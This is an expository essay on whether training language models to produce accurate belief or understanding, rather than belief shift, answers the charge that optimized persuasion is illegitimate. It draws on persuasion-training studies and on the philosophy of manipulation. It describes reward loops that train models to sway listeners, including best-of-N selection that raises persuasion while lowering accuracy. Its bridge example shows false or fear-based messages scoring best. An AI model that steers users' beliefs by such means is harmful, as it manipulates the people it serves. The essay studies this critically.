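# Whether changing the objective answers the objection that optimized persuasion is illegitimate

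## How a message is chosen for its effect on a listener

In optimized persuasion, a person or program chooses words by their effect on the recipient. Advertisers and political campaigns have long done this slowly, by sending out two versions of a leaflet and printing more of the one that worked. Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, make the process much faster. A developer can have a model write thousands of messages, measure how listeners respond, and adjust the model to write more of the kind that worked.

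One objection to optimized persuasion is that it is illegitimate because the system uses reasons as a means of producing a belief. A common proposal keeps the training method but changes the goal, so that the model learns to leave listeners with accurate beliefs, or with understanding, rather than to win their agreement. People disagree about whether the new goal answers the objection, and much of the disagreement depends on how the training works.

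### The training loop

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the program draws one. The same prompt can therefore lead to many different messages, some likely and some rare. Training on a listener's response shifts those probabilities, in a loop of four steps:

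1. The model writes several candidate messages for the same situation.
2. A listener reads each message and responds. The listener can be a person, or a second language model that plays one.
3. A formula turns the response into a number, the reward.
4. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal parameters so that messages like the high-scoring ones become more likely and messages like the low-scoring ones less likely.

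The loop then repeats with the adjusted model. In this process, which engineers call reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a reward, and changes in whatever direction brings more reward, so nobody has to specify which arguments work.

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, built such a loop out of two models. The sender argues for a position on a debating topic, and the receiver reads the argument and picks a stance. Training updates only the sender. The sender's reward is its payoff from the receiver's final stance, minus the payoff it could expect before it wrote anything. That payoff rises as the stance moves toward the target position, whether or not the position is true. Even a small sender became markedly more persuasive under this training, and the gain carried over to other kinds of receivers. To check that a model can stand in for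 a person, Cheng and You had 45 people review 149 conversations, and the receiver's beliefs appeared to move in reasonable directions and by reasonable amounts. This is modest support, since the reviewers were judging the receiver's reactions to the arguments rather than their own.

A simulated listener also permits measurements that a human listener would hardly tolerate. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) let the listener reply as usual after each turn, then put three yes-or-no questions to a copy of it, which they discard. The questions are whether the persuader has understood the listener's worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether the listener is more open to the proposal than before. None is about whether the proposal is good. For each question, the program measures how much more probability the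 listener gives to "yes" than to "no". It averages these differences and rewards the persuader in proportion to the change since the previous turn, because rewarding the level would credit the persuader for receptiveness it did not cause. A further reward depends in part on the final decision, with +3 for full acceptance and −3 for a refusal. The trained persuader won full acceptance in 52.5 percent of 120 test scenarios, against 35.8 percent for the best version rewarded on outcomes alone.

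People are slower and more expensive than simulated listeners, so developers who want human responses often collect a large batch and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the rest. The best-known reward models predict approval. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The reward model learns to score answers so that the gap between two scores predicts the share of annotators who will prefer the higher-scoring answer. Equal scores predict an even split, and a gap of one point predicts that about 73 percent will prefer the higher-scoring answer. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

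Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, trained a reward model to predict changes in belief. It was trained on 56,283 conversations in which British adults discussed political issues with language models and rated their agreement with a statement before and after, on a percentage scale. The researchers then used the reward model to choose replies, without retraining the language model that wrote them. At each turn the language model generated 12 candidate replies (20 in a later study), and the person saw only the one that the reward model predicted would be most persuasive. On two open-source models, this technique, called best-of-N selection, raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 percentage points on average and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points.

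Selecting among finished messages is closely related to retraining the model that writes them, though it looks gentler. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) cites a result that best-of-N, in the limit, maximizes the same quantity as reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift. With either method, the message reaches the listener because of an effect that someone measured or predicted. This is called *selection for effect*. It differs from choosing a message for other reasons, even if that message happens to have the same effect.

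### Four kinds of goal

The loop runs the same way whatever the formula in its third step measures. A *listener-effect objective* scores a message by its effect on the listener's mind. The simplest kind is a *belief-shift objective*, which rewards movement toward a conclusion the designer fixed in advance. All the persuaders described so far had a belief-shift objective, as did the simulated prosecutors in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026). The prosecutors' reward was essentially a juror's final belief in guilt minus the juror's initial belief.

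An *epistemic target* also scores a message by its effect on the listener, but it rewards accurate belief, knowledge, understanding, or calibration. A person is calibrated if, for example, about 70 percent of the things they believe with 70 percent confidence are true. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) rewarded text that let a reader accurately forecast the answers to questions. The designer of such a system need not favor any conclusion, but someone must know the right answers during training.

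A *message-based objective* scores the message itself, for example on its truth, its relevance and the soundness of its argument, without considering the listener. Band and colleagues trained one of their comparison models with a reward of this type, which depended only on whether the text answered a question correctly.

*Imitation training* teaches a model to reproduce the text that human speakers would produce, without scoring that text for its effect on a listener. Every language model begins with a form of it. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of mostly human writing, and many then fine-tune it on example answers that people have written for this purpose.

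Real systems do not always fit under one heading. An approval rating is a listener effect when it records how pleased the person addressed was, and comes closer to a message-based score when a specialist checks the answer for errors. Hackenburg and colleagues also tried imitation, but the roughly 9,000 conversations that they had their models copy were the most persuasive ones from an earlier study, so selection for effect had already happened in the data. (The copying made almost no difference to persuasiveness: 0.26 points, which chance could explain.)

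Training can also reward only what a computer can record. Nobody can measure understanding directly, so the designer uses a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the state the designer wants. Examples include a position on a slider, a quiz answer and a simulated listener's stated probability. Whether a proxy tracks the state is a separate question from whether the state is worth aiming at, but objections on these two points are easily confused.

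### Four messages about a bridge

A small invented example shows how the goals differ. A listener gives even odds to the claim that a bridge needs repair. An inspector then finds a kind of crack that is four times as common on bridges that need repair as on bridges that do not. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, multiplies the prior odds of 1:1 by four to give odds of 4:1, so the evidence justifies believing the claim with a probability of 0.80.

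This listener, however, underreacts to evidence. Behavioral economists describe the habit with a formula known as Grether's model, which Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, use to build simulated listeners who reason imperfectly. For a claim that is either true or false it amounts to this:

odds after = (odds before)^α × (evidence ratio)^β

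When both exponents equal 1, the formula is Bayes' rule. When β is between 0 and 1, evidence moves the listener less than Bayes' rule says it should. The listener in the example has a β of 0.5, so we take the square root of the evidence ratio. The value of α makes no difference here because the prior odds are even. Developers have a practical reason to model imperfect reasoners. Cheng and colleagues found that small models trained against a mixture of them shifted beliefs 2.5 to 12 percent more than models trained only against listeners who follow Bayes' rule.

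Now suppose that a system can send this listener one of four messages.

- Message A reports the evidence plainly, as 4 to 1. The square root of 4 is 2, so the listener ends at odds of 2:1, a belief of 0.67.
- Message B falsely reports the evidence as 16 to 1. The square root of 16 is 4, and the listener ends at 0.80.
- Message C gives the true ratio and explains why it deserves full weight. Of 100 bridges, it says, picture 50 that need repair and 50 that do not. If the crack appears on 40 of the first group, it appears on 10 of the second, so 40 of the 50 cracked bridges need repair. The listener follows the explanation, β rises to 1, and the belief is 0.80.
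- Message D tells a frightening anecdote about a family on a bridge that collapsed. The listener ends at 0.95, a figure that is simply part of the example, since the formula has no term for fear.

| Message | Belief afterwards | Belief shift | Rank by expected accuracy | Judge of soundness | Imitation training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: plain report | 0.67 | +0.17 | third | passes | as often as human speakers use it |
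| B: false 16 to 1 | 0.80 | +0.30 | equal first | fails | as often as human speakers use it |
| C: explanation | 0.80 | +0.30 | equal first | passes | as often as human speakers use it |
| D: frightening anecdote | 0.95 | +0.45 | fourth | fails | as often as human speakers use it |

D scores highest on a belief-shift objective, by a wide margin. Expected accuracy is how well a belief would score on average, given that the claim is true in 80 percent of cases like this one. B and C tie for first on this measure because both leave the listener at 0.80. A judge of soundness, whether a person or a program, passes A and C and has no reason to prefer C on soundness alone, although A leaves this listener short of what the evidence supports. Imitation training does not select a single best message. If thirty speakers in a hundred would tell the story about the family, the model tells it about three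 times in ten.

### Reasons and causes of belief

B and C have the same effect, but most people would say that only one of them treats the listener properly. People usually explain the difference by distinguishing reasons from causes. A *reason* for a belief counts in favor of holding it, while a *cause* brings the belief about. The crack in the bridge was a reason to think the bridge needed repair even before anyone had seen it, when it had not yet caused any belief. A drug or a blow to the head could cause the same belief without counting in favor of it. Often one thing is both a reason and a cause. In messages A and C, the crack supports the claim, and the listener's mind changes because the listener grasps that support.

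One test is whether the listener's belief would change if the reasons for it changed. Philosophers call a belief that passes this test *reason-responsive*. Suppose the inspector reports the next day that the crack was a shadow on the photograph. The listener who received A or C goes back to even odds. The listener who received D may well stay frightened, since the anecdote never depended on the crack. B is harder to classify, because its listener would also drop the belief, and to that extent is responding to reasons, but the message claimed stronger evidence than there was.

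Anecdotes are also hard to classify. A true story about a collapse is some evidence that bridges of that type can fail, but it is much too weak to justify a jump to 0.95. So the distinction between reasons and causes does not by itself sort messages into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives two definitions that experts often use. Manipulation is influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding. Rational persuasion uses honest and rational arguments, so that the person authentically endorses the new belief. The report adds that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence in practice. This disagreement matters to developers, who must decide what counts as manipulation before they can train a model to avoid it or monitor its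 output for it.

This report therefore has to use *manipulation* loosely, to mean illegitimate influence on a mind that is neither force nor honest reason-giving. Message C seems safely outside this definition, because every argument in it is honest and the listener endorses the conclusion after thinking it through. That is less clear if a system drafted forty messages, tried each on a simulated copy of the listener, and sent C because it scored best, without the listener knowing about the other thirty-nine.

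## Why selection for effect is said to be illegitimate whatever the effect

If a system sent message C, the honest explanation, because it scored best out of forty drafts, nobody can fault the words. A complaint has to be about how the system chose them, and it stays the same whether the score measured agreement or accuracy. Set out as an argument, it runs like this:

1. A system with a listener-effect objective ranks messages only by what happens in the listener's mind.
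2. The quality of a reason therefore counts in the ranking only so far as it helps to produce the desired effect.
3. Whoever influences a listener through such a ranking fails to treat the listener as someone to be reasoned with, and influence of that kind is illegitimate.
4. A new desired effect changes which messages rank highest, but premises 1 to 3 remain true.

Anyone who accepts all four premises must conclude that a system aiming at accurate belief or understanding is as open to the objection as one aiming at agreement. An objector can grant that every message is true and that every listener ends up unharmed and better informed, and still object. Evidence about outcomes therefore cannot settle the matter, and the argument depends mainly on premise 3. That premise draws on philosophers who wrote mostly about how people treat one another.

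### Reasons as levers

The image of reasons as levers comes from Claudia Mills's article "Politics and Manipulation" (1995), which describes a manipulator as interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, 2018). For a manipulator, a bad reason may work as well as a good one, or better. Mills's justifiers and levers correspond to reasons and causes. A system that aims at accuracy ranks the four bridge messages differently from a belief-shift system, but it too ranks them only by where the listener's belief ends up.

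Mills's definition of manipulation is narrower than her image of levers suggests. She defines it as knowingly offering bad reasons disguised as good ones, so message C is not manipulation, however the system came to send it. The objection therefore uses Mills's description of what interests a manipulator without her account of what a manipulator does. The two are connected if the problem with wanting levers is that whoever wants them will eventually use a bad one. But then a system that never used a bad one would pose a risk without having done anything wrong, and the objector needs the interest in levers to be wrong in itself.

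P. F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) offers some support for that stronger claim. Strawson contrasts two attitudes we can take toward a person. In the participant attitude, we argue with people, thank them, resent them and hold them to what they said. In the objective attitude, we see a person as someone to manage, handle, cure or train. If our attitude to someone is wholly objective, we can talk and even negotiate with them, but we can only pretend to reason with them. A speaker who recites an argument while watching only for its effect seems to be pretending in this way. Strawson did not think the objective attitude was always wrong. We take it toward small children and people with severe mental illness, and sometimes toward anyone, out of curiosity or to escape the strain of involvement. The people with a grievance are therefore mainly competent adults who thought they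 were having a conversation.

Jürgen Habermas draws a similar line in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), between action oriented to success and action oriented to understanding. A speaker oriented to success uses words to bring about a result already chosen. A speaker oriented to understanding makes claims that the hearer may challenge (that the statement is true, that the speaker is entitled to make it, that the speaker means it) and proceeds only if the hearer, who is free to refuse, agrees. A refusal may then show that the speaker is wrong. Liu, Shen and colleagues scored a refusal as −3 when they trained their persuader, and the training made whatever had led to the refusal less likely.

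Habermas uses "understanding" to mean an agreement between two parties, either of whom might have had to give way. As an epistemic target, understanding is a state of one listener, which a system could produce without being open to correction itself. In Habermas's terms, such a system is still oriented to success, where success is the listener's understanding. Habermas supports premise 4 more directly than any other source of the objection does.

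### Indifference to revealing reasons

Neither Strawson nor Habermas offers a test that could distinguish one training objective from another. Michael Klenk comes closer in *Interpersonal Manipulation*. He argues that a persuader wants the listener to change only insofar as the change comes from understanding the reasons for it, while a manipulator uses whatever method works, without caring whether the listener understands the reasons. Klenk first called this negligence or carelessness. He later preferred "indifference" because the earlier wording suggested laziness, and manipulators often take great pains (Klenk 2024, *Rethinking Manipulation*).

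The account rests on two conditions, and an influencer who fails either of them manipulates:

- If the method had not revealed reasons to the listener, the influencer would have chosen a different one.
- If the influencer had chosen some method, that method would have revealed reasons to the listener.

For Klenk, a method reveals reasons if it makes people more likely to do or believe what the reasons support, and to do so because they recognize those reasons. Like an argument, a picture or a show of alarm can qualify, because it can help someone see what matters.

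Both conditions concern what would have happened in other circumstances, so nobody can check them by reading the message. Klenk's example is a politician who finds that voters care about the environment. She gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins the election, though she does not care about the environment at all. The voters reasoned well, perhaps to a true conclusion, and Klenk still counts them as manipulated, because the politician used the arguments only for their effect. (He credits the case to Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, which argues that a person can manipulate with nothing but sound arguments.)

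A system that aims at accurate belief resembles this politician. Messages B and C both leave the listener at 0.80, so the system rates the false ratio and the honest explanation equally. If the drafts had included B but not C, it would have sent B. It fails the second condition. It also fails the first, because it would have kept C even if C had revealed nothing, as long as the listener still ended at 0.80.

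The example of the politician may prove less than it seems to, because she does two questionable things at once. She picks arguments for their effect, and she lets voters think she has a conviction that she lacks. Voters choose a person as well as a policy, and her indifference bears on whether she will keep her word. Klenk himself remarks that they might not have voted for her had they known about it. Suppose instead that she announces that she has no opinion about the environment, hands out the arguments that did best with test audiences, and invites everyone to check them. She seems cynical, but it is much less clear that she manipulates anyone. A program that explains cracks in bridges is not running for office and does not need to feign a conviction, so the intuition about the politician may not carry over to it.

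In Klenk's example of a school cafeteria, the manager places healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it, without any pretense. Klenk thinks this is arguably manipulation too. But the placement gives pupils no reasons, good or bad, so the example cannot show that choosing *good arguments* for their effect is wrong. The dispute is about openly selecting honest explanations for their effect, and neither example settles it.

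Klenk thinks influencers can seek an effect for their own ends without manipulating anyone, as long as concern for revealing reasons governs their choice of means. A marketer who puts up a poster setting out the real benefits of a new medicine is not manipulating the people who walk past, even if the marketer doesn't care about their aims. Klenk also rejects defining manipulation as indifference to whether the resulting change is reasonable, because someone who cares only about the process does not seem manipulative to him, while someone who cares only about the outcome does. If he is right, an accuracy target does not fix the problem, because it supplies concern for the outcome rather than the process.

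Disclosing the selection would not make it legitimate either. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk uses an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill to argue against the popular view that manipulation is always hidden. A father who does not want his daughter to visit New York repeatedly tells her that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip, even though she can see exactly what he is doing. By the same reasoning, labeling a message as one that a program picked from forty drafts would not change what the program selected for.

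### An account on which the goal does matter

Robert Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, also writes of psychological levers, but reaches nearly the opposite verdict on changing the objective. His levers are belief, desire and emotion, and each has ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, and the ones a person attends to should be relevant. Desires should fit the person's judgment of what there is most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. Manipulating someone means trying to move a lever away from its ideal setting, as Iago does when he feeds Othello's jealousy with evidence he knows is worthless.

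On Noggle's account, now known as the trickery account, someone who tries to move a lever *toward* its ideal setting does not manipulate, even by non-rational means. His example is a person who describes starving children in vivid detail so that a listener will be sad enough to give the children's suffering its proper weight. Noggle calls this a kind of counseling.

For Noggle, the ideal that counts is the one the influencer believes in. One reason is that lying works the same way, since a liar says what he disbelieves, whether or not it is false. Another is that it makes little sense to forbid people to manipulate if they cannot tell when they are doing it. Noggle accepts the uncomfortable consequence that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear does not manipulate, because he thinks the fear is appropriate, although he does wrong in another way.

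On this account, changing the objective can make optimized persuasion legitimate. A developer who rewards a juror's belief in guilt, whatever the evidence, is prepared to push that belief away from the truth, while one who rewards accuracy wants to push it toward the truth, and message C is an innocent way to do that. Message B is a harder case for Noggle because he counts any lie as manipulation, and a person who knowingly reported a ratio of 16 to 1 would be lying even if the listener's belief about the bridge became more accurate.

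Klenk offers the politician and the cafeteria manager as counterexamples to Noggle, since neither wants people to fall short of any ideal. A defender of the trickery account can deny that they manipulate, and the doubts about the politician give that answer some support. The underlying dispute is about what makes manipulation bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Noggle's latest version of the account (2025) traces it to the badness of the mistakes that manipulators induce, and that this raises the worry of leaving out why people experience manipulation as a violation. A system that reliably prevented mistakes would answer the objection if manipulation is bad because of the mistakes, but not if it is bad because somebody operates the listener like a device.

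### What the loop selects for

A distinction from the philosophy of biology lets us state Premise 2 more exactly. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Elliott Sober describes a child's toy, a closed tube holding balls of several sizes. Partitions with holes divide the tube into levels, and the holes get smaller toward the bottom. When the child shakes the tube, only the smallest balls, which are all green, reach the lowest level. Sober says that there is selection *of* green balls, because they get through, but selection *for* small size, because size is what gets them through.

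The objector alleges that a training loop may produce selection of sound arguments without selection for soundness. A model trained on accuracy might send mostly sound arguments, but their soundness might still be incidental to why they were selected.

This is sometimes true. Messages B and C score the same for the listener who underreacts to evidence, so soundness makes no difference between them. But it cannot be true in general. If listeners check what they read and discard bad arguments, soundness helps a message succeed, and a ranking based on effect then selects for soundness in Sober's full sense. Similarly, biologists say that there is selection for speed in gazelles when speed saves them from predators, even though natural selection depends only on how many offspring survive.

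So an objector cannot say that the quality of reasons plays no part, but the part it plays depends on the listener. An example is the choice between messages A and B alone, under an objective that rewards expected accuracy, when the justified belief is 0.80.

| Listener | Belief after honest report (A) | Belief after false report (B) | Message with higher expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 0.80 | 0.94 | A |
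| Underreacts (β = 0.5) | 0.67 | 0.80 | B |

The first two rows have the same objective, an accuracy reward, which favors honesty with a good reasoner and a falsehood with a poor one. On this reading premise 2 is correct, and it closely fits Klenk's two conditions, which also concern what would have happened with other methods or other listeners. But it does not follow that soundness doesn't matter when it does produce the effect.

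Premise 1 is also true only of a pure listener-effect objective. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and they could also discard unsound drafts before ranking the rest. In an example that resembles such a filter, Klenk imagines an influencer who can reach Mr. Spock, the relentlessly logical *Star Trek* character, only through written proofs. Proofs always reveal reasons to Spock, so the first condition alone would make it impossible to manipulate him. Klenk thinks this result is wrong and adds the second condition to avoid it. But the second condition, as worded, does not help, because if proofs are the only available means, whatever the influencer chose would reveal reasons. A system that picked the most effective message from a stock of sound ones would pass both conditions in the same way, even though Klenk's remarks suggest that he would still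 object to it.

### Who manipulates when nobody means to

The attitudes Strawson describes and the intentions Noggle describes belong to people. A language model may have neither, and the developer who set its objective will usually never have seen the message a particular listener receives. It is therefore not obvious who counts as "whoever influences a listener" in premise 3.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an algorithm that tries variations of a digital platform and keeps those that increase some behavior, such as buying a product or voting for a candidate. The algorithm may settle on methods that we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them deliberately. One response is that manipulation does not require an intention. Another is that it does, so this is not manipulation, though some philosophers allow that machines manipulate in a looser sense. One could also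 blame the designer for taking too little care.

In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) argues that a means of influence is manipulative if its function is not to reveal reasons, whatever anyone intended. He counts functions as goals, so even a simple artifact can have a goal without having intentions. A "watch next" suggestion on a video site, for example, has the function of keeping people watching. Klenk also gives the example of software that tests two versions of a web page and automatically installs the winner. The winning page may be full of tricks, even though the person who switched on the software wanted sales and never meant to trick a customer. Klenk described language models tuned for effective influence as a possible future use, and Cheng and You and others have since trained such models.

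This reading is in one respect easier to apply to trained systems than to people, because we can read a model's reward formula but have to guess at a politician's motives to decide whether she cares about revealing reasons. But the reading also has drawbacks. Klenk admits that it may classify every generative system as manipulative, which would erase the line between legitimate and illegitimate uses that the account is meant to draw.

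A second difficulty is with the test Klenk tentatively proposes, which compares what the system sent with what it would have sent if it had aimed to reveal reasons. A difference is a sign of indifference. The test finds a difference for message B but not for message C, because a system that aimed to reveal reasons would also have sent C. It therefore misses the case that separates this objection from an ordinary complaint about false or frightening messages.

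Placing the fault with the developer makes the objection about a person's attitude again, but it also narrows the charge. The philosopher Marcia Baron, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that manipulation requires only the aim of getting one's way and recklessness about the method. This fits a developer who rewards belief in guilt and never checks how the model persuades people well. The charge of recklessness weakens as developers take more care, and it hardly applies to one who rewards accuracy, reads the winning messages and removes the falsehoods. Only the version of the objection about function would still apply to that developer's system, and that version is the furthest removed from anyone's attitude toward the listener.

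### From manipulation to illegitimacy

Even if sending C is manipulation, premise 3 also requires it to be illegitimate. Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong all things considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. On a common view, manipulation is presumptively wrong, but circumstances can cancel or outweigh the presumption. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right. An objector who accepted her view would have to name the right that sending C infringes, perhaps a right to know how a message came about.

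For Klenk, whether manipulation is wrong depends on context. It is wrong where the norms of a situation call for persuasion. Lovers may sometimes manipulate each other without fault, and parents often manipulate young children, though this becomes less acceptable as the children grow up. On this view, premise 3 is strongest where people are entitled to reasons, as when a resident asks an inspector whether a bridge is safe. It is weaker where someone has chosen to be steered, for instance by signing up for a program that keeps reminding them to exercise.

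Unavoidable effects do not excuse deliberate ones, so a developer cannot defend picking a message for its good effect merely by pointing out that every message has some effect on its reader. The encyclopedia answers a similar defense of "nudges", small changes in how people meet a choice that steer them toward a better one, with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers inevitably bump into one another, but this does not entitle a job applicant to bump a rival out of the door just before it closes. The example is less useful for judging message C, because the rival is plainly injured, while the listener who receives C has suffered nothing except, possibly, the selection itself.

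### An objective of revealing reasons

Premise 4 holds that changing the desired effect can never help. Klenk's account, which gives premise 3 its clearest test, counts against premise 4. In his view, an influencer avoids manipulation by choosing a method because it reveals reasons. He defines revealing reasons partly by its effect on listeners, who become more likely to follow reasons because they recognize them. In principle, a system could score messages by this mental effect.

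Suppose a system selected messages for how well they revealed reasons to the listener, and its score measured this perfectly. If a message had revealed no reasons, it would have scored badly and the system would have sent another, so the system meets the first condition. It also meets the second, because any message it chose would have revealed reasons, provided at least one draft in the batch did. Revealing reasons would also be the function of its messages, as the reading without intentions requires. Yet the system would still have a listener-effect objective. Premises 1 and 2 would be true of it, and on Klenk's account premise 3 would be false.

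A follower of Strawson or Habermas can reject this, because managing people toward good reasoning is still managing them. But they would then lose the support of Klenk's two conditions, and would have to explain what the listener lacks when every message exists to help that listener see reasons. Alternatively, an objector can keep Klenk's account and deny that any objective defined by an effect on the listener is an objective of revealing reasons. The objector would say that a score records a state of the listener, and that a system can usually produce that state in more than one way.

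Expected accuracy about one bridge is open to this objection, because message B gets the listener to 0.80 by misreporting the evidence. A more demanding objective would be less open to it. Suppose the listener then judges a second bridge, again starting at even odds, and sees a crack that is nine times as common on bridges that need repair. The listener who received B still underreacts and ends at 0.75, while the listener who received C has learned to give evidence its full weight and ends at the correct figure, 0.90. An objective that also counted the accuracy of the second belief would rank C above B. An objector will reply that a cleverer message could pass this second test without revealing reasons. That reply would fail if the objective were a state of mind that a person can reach only by grasping reasons, and Plato thought that knowledge, unlike true belief, was such a state.

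## The reply that knowledge and understanding can only be reached through reasons

In Plato's *Gorgias* (454–455), Socrates asks the orator Gorgias what kind of persuasion rhetoric produces. They agree that people who have learned something and people who merely believe it have both been persuaded. Since beliefs can be false but knowledge cannot, they distinguish persuasion that produces knowledge from persuasion that produces only belief. Gorgias concedes that orators in the law courts produce only belief, and Socrates adds that they could hardly teach such a large crowd about such weighty matters in so short a time. On this account, teaching is also a form of persuasion, but it differs from oratory because it gives the listener knowledge.

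The *Meno* (97–98) explains why knowledge is worth more than true opinion. A guide with a correct opinion about the road to Larissa gets travelers there just as well as one who knows the road, so Meno wonders why anyone should prize knowledge more. Socrates compares true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, which were said to run away unless tied down. True opinions do good while they stay, but they escape until their owner ties them down by working out why they are true. Earlier in the dialogue, a slave boy answers a geometry problem correctly under questioning. Socrates says that the boy's new opinions are like a dream, and that he will know the answer only after he has reasoned it through himself, with someone asking him the same questions many times and in many ways.

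Plato evidently did not think it wrong in itself to fit a speech to its hearer. In the *Phaedrus* (270–272), Socrates says that an expert speaker must know the soul as a doctor must know the body. This means knowing the kinds of soul and of speech, and which speech persuades which soul and why. The speaker must also recognize each kind of person in practice and know when to speak and when to keep quiet. Elsewhere in the dialogue, Socrates insists that the speaker know the truth about the subject too. Without that last requirement, this is close to what a model learns about its listeners in training.

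### The constitutive argument

A reply to the objection that optimized persuasion is illegitimate can be built from these passages:

1. A listener knows or understands something only if the listener believes it for good reasons.
2. A message that produced the belief in some other way would not have produced knowledge or understanding, so a system rewarded for producing them would give it no credit.
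3. A system that selects messages for producing knowledge or understanding therefore selects them for leading listeners to good reasons.

Philosophers call this kind of connection *constitutive*. Reasons are part of what makes a state understanding, so a more efficient route could not replace them. Similarly, a player cannot checkmate an opponent by knocking over the king, however much they want to win.

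If the argument works, the objector's second premise remains true but is a much weaker objection. The quality of a reason still matters only so far as it helps to produce the effect. But the worry about levers was that a bad reason might work as well as a good one, and it can't when the effect is knowledge or understanding.

The argument depends on what it means to believe something *for* a reason. A person can have an excellent reason for a belief but hold it because of something else. The *basing relation* is epistemologists' term for the link between a belief and the reasons for which a person actually holds it. Mitchell and Douglas (2024) give this example in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*. During a phone call, you urge a friend to replace her old phone because it is insecure. She doesn't care about privacy, but while you talk she notices how poor the sound is and decides to buy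 a new one. You gave her good reasons and she reached your conclusion, but not because of those reasons.

Mitchell and Douglas therefore include basing in their account of rational persuasion. They propose that a speaker rationally persuades someone if the speaker gets them to adopt an attitude purely by giving reasons for it, the person adopts it because they recognize some of those reasons, and the speaker intends all of this. A developer who sincerely rewards understanding seems to intend something very similar.

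McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, points out that a message full of arguments may persuade a listener because its conclusion suits their politics, or because those politics lead them to give the arguments too much weight. A score for knowledge or understanding would have to distinguish these cases from genuine persuasion by argument, which a belief-shift score could not do. Whether any test can make that distinction is a separate question.

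Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a belief to be based on a reason. On a common view, the reason must cause or sustain the belief in the right way. Keith Lehrer (1971) challenged this with the case of a superstitious lawyer who believes his client is innocent because of a tarot reading. The belief leads him to reexamine the evidence, and he finds a complicated but sound proof of innocence. He understands the proof, but the crime stirs such strong feelings that he could not believe his client innocent without his faith in the cards. Lehrer thought that the lawyer knows his client is innocent. Many philosophers disagree, because the lawyer's faith in the cards sustains his belief. If Lehrer is right, a system could produce knowledge in listeners who recognize good reasons but do not believe because of them, and the first step of the constitutive argument would need weakening.

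### How closely each target is tied to reasons

Accurate belief and calibration, by contrast, can be reached without going through reasons. Message B misreports the evidence about the bridge as 16 to 1, yet a listener who underreacts to evidence ends up with exactly the right figure. Someone who answers every question about whether a bridge needs repair by giving the percentage of all bridges that need it is perfectly calibrated, even if they have never checked a bridge for cracks.

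The philosopher Stephen John, whose work McKenna discusses, defends something close to message B. He argues that a climate scientist may be justified in giving a policymaker a spuriously precise estimate if the policymaker would dismiss an honest one as too complex. The policymaker ends up with a well-established belief. McKenna replies that this argument relies on the enormous stakes of climate change, so it doesn't extend to science communication in general. He also thinks the practice may backfire, since on John's own analysis people who reject scientific claims often suspect scientists of being less than honest, and reject the claims for that reason.

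Knowledge is harder to produce by trickery, but a listener can know something without having the grounds for it. A fifth message, E, might give only an experienced inspector's estimate that there is an 80 percent chance the bridge needs repair. The listener trusts the inspector and adopts the figure. Most philosophers would say that this listener, who has never heard of the crack, now knows that the bridge probably needs repair, just as most people know the distance to the moon.

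This listener still has a reason, namely the word of someone reliable. In *The Ethics of Persuasion*, Galley (2026) takes up Sarah McGrath's distinction between *transparent* evidence, which indicates that a claim is true and shows why, and *opaque* evidence, which indicates only that it is true. If an exam asks you to prove a theorem, the question is opaque evidence for the theorem, because examiners rarely ask for proofs of falsehoods. The proof is transparent evidence. Message E, like the exam question, is opaque evidence.

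If opaque evidence can satisfy the requirement that knowledge and understanding be reached through reasons, that requirement may be weak. Neil Levy, another philosopher McKenna discusses, argues that even some nudges give people reasons. An employer who automatically enrolls new staff in a pension plan is in effect recommending it, and if the staff have grounds to trust the employer, staying enrolled is a rational response to evidence. McKenna accepts this for some nudges, but not for the picture of a fly that designers put in urinals to improve people's aim, which gives no reason for anything. A system rewarded for giving people knowledge could therefore meet its target largely by earning their trust and telling them its conclusions. That may be respectable, but people don't usually call it reasoning with someone.

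Message B is also a problem for this reply. On a traditional view, nobody can gain knowledge by inference from a falsehood, so B could not give the listener knowledge. But Ted Warfield (2005) describes a speaker who counts 53 people in an audience of 52 and concludes that 100 handouts will be enough. The speaker surely knows this despite the wrong count, since the true number would have supported the same conclusion. Similarly, the listener who receives B infers from the false ratio of 16 to 1 that the bridge probably needs repair, and the true ratio of 4 to 1 would also have supported that. It is at least disputable whether a lie can lead to knowledge in this way.

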